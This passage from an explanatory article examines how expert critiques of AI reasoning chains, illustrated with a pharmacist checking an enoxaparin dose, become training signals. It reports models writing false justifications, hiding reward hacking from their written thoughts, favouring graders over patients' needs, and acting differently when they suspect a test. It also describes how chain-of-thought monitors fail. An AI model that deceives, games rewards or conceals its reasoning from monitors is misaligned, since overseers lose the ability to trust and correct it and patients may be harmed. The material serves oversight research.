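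To test whether a model relies on its written reasoning, someone has to change the case or the reasoning and run the model again. A pharmacist could put a wrong order in the notes and see whether the recommended dose follows it. A researcher could edit the written reasoning, replacing 27 mL/min with 44, and see whether the model switches to the twice-daily dose. If it doesn't, it may never have relied on the written figure, or it may have detected the edit. Pharmacists can help by choosing changes that ought to alter the dose.

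*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (the steps it took). Whether the model copied the order concerns influence, and whether it applied the factor of 0.85 concerns process.

Models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models,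 more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint were faithful by other measures.

A model's use of a hint is harder to hide when the hint requires real computation. Arav Dhoot found that 11 models readily followed simple hints, but wrote out their reasoning when using the hint required a calculation. This isn't reassuring for dose calculations, because models no longer need to write them down.

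### How a critique becomes a training signal

Pharmacists can read a few thousand chains for a developer, but training may involve millions. The developer therefore uses the critiques to build an automatic grader:

1. **Critics label the steps.** A pharmacist marks steps one to five of the original enoxaparin chain as sound and step six as faulty. Steps seven to ten only carry the wrong number forward, so the buyer has to tell critics in advance how to mark them.
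2. **A reward model learns to predict the labels.** For each step, it estimates the probability p that a critic would accept it. Its penalty is −ln p if the critic accepted the step and −ln(1 − p) if the critic rejected it. Giving step six a 90% chance of acceptance costs 2.30, while giving it 20% costs 0.22. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty.
3. **The reward model grades new chains.** One way is to multiply the probabilities for all the steps. Ten steps at 98% each score 0.82. If step six gets only 20%, the score drops to 0.17.
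4. **Reinforcement learning changes the original model.** The model writes several chains for each question. Training makes chains with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

Training on answers alone rewards mistakes that happen to lead to the right answer. Labels on steps avoid this problem. *InT* explains that answer-only training also weakens the good steps in a failed chain of reasoning. It adds that reward models are hard to train well enough to identify the steps that would correct a chain.

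By the fourth step, the pharmacist no longer takes part. The model's score depends on whether its text resembles text that pharmacists accepted.

### Pleasing honest critics without reasoning better

Training on critiques can go wrong even if every critic is honest and careful. Suppose 20 of every 100 reasoning chains are flawed. Ten contain an easily spotted error, such as a slip in a formula, which pharmacists catch 90% of the time. The other ten contain a subtle error, such as a missing check for bleeding, which they catch 30% of the time. Training then removes eight of the ten easily spotted errors. The table compares two possible results. In one, all eight corrected chains become sound. In the other, four become sound and four contain a subtle error instead.

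| Per 100 chains | Before training | All eight become sound | Four become sound, four subtly flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Flawed chains that critics reject | 12 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Flawed chains that critics miss | 8 | 7.2 | 10 |

In the last column, more flawed chains get past the critics and could reach patients, even though the total number of flawed chains has fallen from 20 to 16. Critics also reject half as many chains as before, which could be mistaken for a large improvement. Training can produce this shift because, on a question that the model can't answer properly, a subtle error scores better than an obvious one. The problem is worse if the reward model accepts some errors that a pharmacist would have caught.

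Training on critiques can also remove honest admissions. If a chain of thought includes the line "the notes already say 60 mg, so I will recommend that", a pharmacist would rightly mark it as poor reasoning. The model can score better by calculating the dose properly, or by copying the dose from the notes without saying so.

Google found a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The run put training pressure on the model's written thoughts, and Google looked for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task). During training, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the written thoughts fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number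 of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the thoughts were hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

The comparison is good evidence that training on the chain of thought caused the model's silence, although we can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google was also studying reward hacks rather than expert critiques, but critics who mark down copied answers would create much the same pressure.

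A model may also learn to favour whoever scores it. In a hospital, a model might write what it predicts the reviewing pharmacists will approve, even when its information suggests that the patient needs something else. A developer could test for this by giving the model cases where the grader and the user want different things, and checking whether it sides with the grader more often as training continues.

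### How much the written chain still reveals

"Monitorability" is how well someone can detect a particular feature of a model's behaviour, such as an intention to cheat, from what the model writes and does. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues called a model's written reasoning a useful but possibly fragile source of evidence, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since tested the monitorability of new models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

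One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that AISI tested which mathematics problems models could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. Such a student could do the enoxaparin arithmetic in a minute or two, so a current model probably doesn't need the written steps to get the dose. Steps that a model doesn't need can still be accurate, but a right answer is no longer evidence that the model followed them.

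Models have also become better at following instructions about what their chains of thought should contain. In March 2026 OpenAI saw poor results on such tests as good news, because a model that can't control its chain probably can't disguise its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later results for chains of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. 凤凰网 notes that recent models still struggle to follow such instructions over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often models control their chains without being told to.

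*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes at OpenAI. Models could do more without written reasoning when their base model had lower perplexity (it predicted text better) and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. The researchers conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through these chains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that all leading developers should publish how their models' unwritten reasoning improves as perplexity falls, as OpenAI has done.

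Both measures are indirect. Inc. Russia reports that, in separate tests, the models with more control over their chains were no better at getting past monitors. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. A smaller model that writes more can sometimes match a stronger model that writes less, but it costs more to run, so buyers may have to pay more for chains that critics can check.

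Reading the chain can mislead a monitor. In a simulation that Exame describes, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference or give the number of cases in its documentation. The two models are closely related and may share blind spots. *Monitoring Monitorability*, however, found in its practical tests that monitors that read the chain did better than those that saw only actions. A buyer could have critics record one verdict on the answer and supporting documents before they open the chain and another afterwards, then compare the two.

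### Deliberative credit assignment

Some researchers want to reward good reasoning in a way that gives models no reason to fake it. *Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal on an online forum, separates the decision to give a reward from the decision about which steps deserve it. In its newer version, the method works as follows:

1. A model writes a chain and an answer. It earns a reward only if the answer is right.
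2. One or more separate AI reviewers read the chain, split it into steps and explain which ones helped to solve the problem. They can't see the model's internal workings.
3. If the reviewers agree, training gives the reward to the helpful steps and nothing to the others. If they agree on only part of the chain, training can use that part alone.

An alternative is to train the model on an edited chain of reasoning that replaces a useless step with a short remark on why to skip it.

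The proposal rests on the prediction that a model will learn faster from critiques when its reasoning chain reflects what it really did. Reviewers can then credit the steps that mattered, whereas an unfaithful chain leads them to credit the wrong ones. Over many rounds, faithful chains should become more common because they lead to better performance. A chain counts as faithful here if it includes all the information that could have changed the model's course, so the model can leave out the obvious.

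Reviewers divide the reward but can't increase it, so according to the proposal, a model gains nothing by impressing them. A reader with experience in this kind of training doubted this, because the model might learn to put on a show of diligence, for example by adding unnecessary double-checks or making deliberate mistakes in order to catch them. The proposer replied that the total reward would stay the same however diligent the model appeared.

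That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because training strengthens individual steps. Suppose the enoxaparin answer earns one point, which reviewers divide equally among steps four, six and eight. Now the model adds a line that "double-checks" a result it already had, and the reviewers count this as helpful too. Each of the four steps gets a quarter of a point, so the total is still one, but training makes the empty check more likely next time. If the model copied the dose from the notes, reviewers might likewise credit the calculation it wrote afterwards. To prevent such habits, honest chains' advantage in learning would have to outweigh the credit reviewers give by mistake.

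The proposal also has to keep the total credit fixed in practice. If every word in a helpful step received the full reward, longer steps would collect more. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* handles this in a related method, without a reviewer, by reducing the credit for some parts of a chain and then rescaling the rest to restore the original total. The method consistently beat a standard training method on mathematics problems, although stronger adjustments made training unstable. This supports the idea that redistributing credit can improve performance, but it doesn't show whether the chains become more honest.

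The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The same reader estimated that careful review would take a model at least as large as the one in training, writing three to four times as much text. With three such reviewers, the system would produce at least ten times as much text as it would without them, and computation would increase even more. The reader also doubted that language models can tell which steps mattered. The proposer thinks the extra computation is worthwhile because models will eventually have nothing more to learn from simple training signals, and suggests rerunning the experiment with each new generation of models if the first attempt fails.

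*Deliberative Credit Assignment* plans experiments starting with mathematical word problems but reports no results. It acknowledges that the method won't make chains of thought more faithful if inventing a justification afterwards works as well as real written reasoning. The AISI findings suggest this is more likely for moderately difficult problems, since a model that can solve them without writing out its reasoning may learn just as fast when its chain of thought plays no part in reaching the answer.

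Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an approach that needs neither critics nor labels. It rewards chains that help a reader predict the model's output. They tried it on three models whose chains had become less monitorable for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged chains. The approach would not catch copying in the dose example, because a calculation that ends in 60 mg predicts the answer perfectly even if the model copied that answer.

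### What the safer uses of critiques give up

Developers can reduce the pressure on chains by limiting how they use critiques.

| Use of critiques | Main benefit | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only | Models never train on the critics' verdicts | The chance to correct bad steps directly |
| Training on answers, with the chain left alone | No direct reward for a chain that looks good | Feedback on steps, and training where nobody can settle the answer |
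| A separate group of critics for testing | A check on whether training has exploited the first group | Part of the expert budget |

A buyer who uses critiques only for evaluation still learns which model reasons better and what kinds of mistakes it makes. A developer who tests 20 versions and releases the critics' favourite is still selecting for pleasing critics, but much more weakly than training that scores millions of chains of reasoning. Where possible, the chains should come from real use, because critics who see only test cases may be judging unusually careful work. Exame cites an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined.

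Training on answers suits dose calculations better than disputes about treatment, because a panel can settle the correct dose. The developer grades only the answer, not the chain of thought, as Google did in its comparison run. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explores the possibility that training on checkable answers makes chains easier to monitor without any reward for doing so. However, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that rewarding the wrong thing can make chains harder to monitor. It also cites work showing that developers can accidentally include chains in the grading, and that training on the answer can also change the chain because the same model writes both. Developers who train on answers therefore need accurate answer keys, which even well-known benchmarks have lacked.

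Holding back a second group of critics can help reveal when the model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model predicts that pharmacists will reject 6% of new chains, but they would actually reject 10%. The second group would need to read about 320 chains to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which costs about $19,000 at $60 per reading. The group stays independent only if the developer keeps its verdicts out of later training.

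A second group with the same training and 40 minutes would also see rejections fall from 12 to 6, as in the last column of the earlier table, and would not notice the shift towards subtle errors. The second group would be more useful if the buyer gave it something the first lacked, such as more time, the patient's full notes or permission to change the case and rerun the model. By changing the notes, the group could also test whether the model calculated the dose or copied it.
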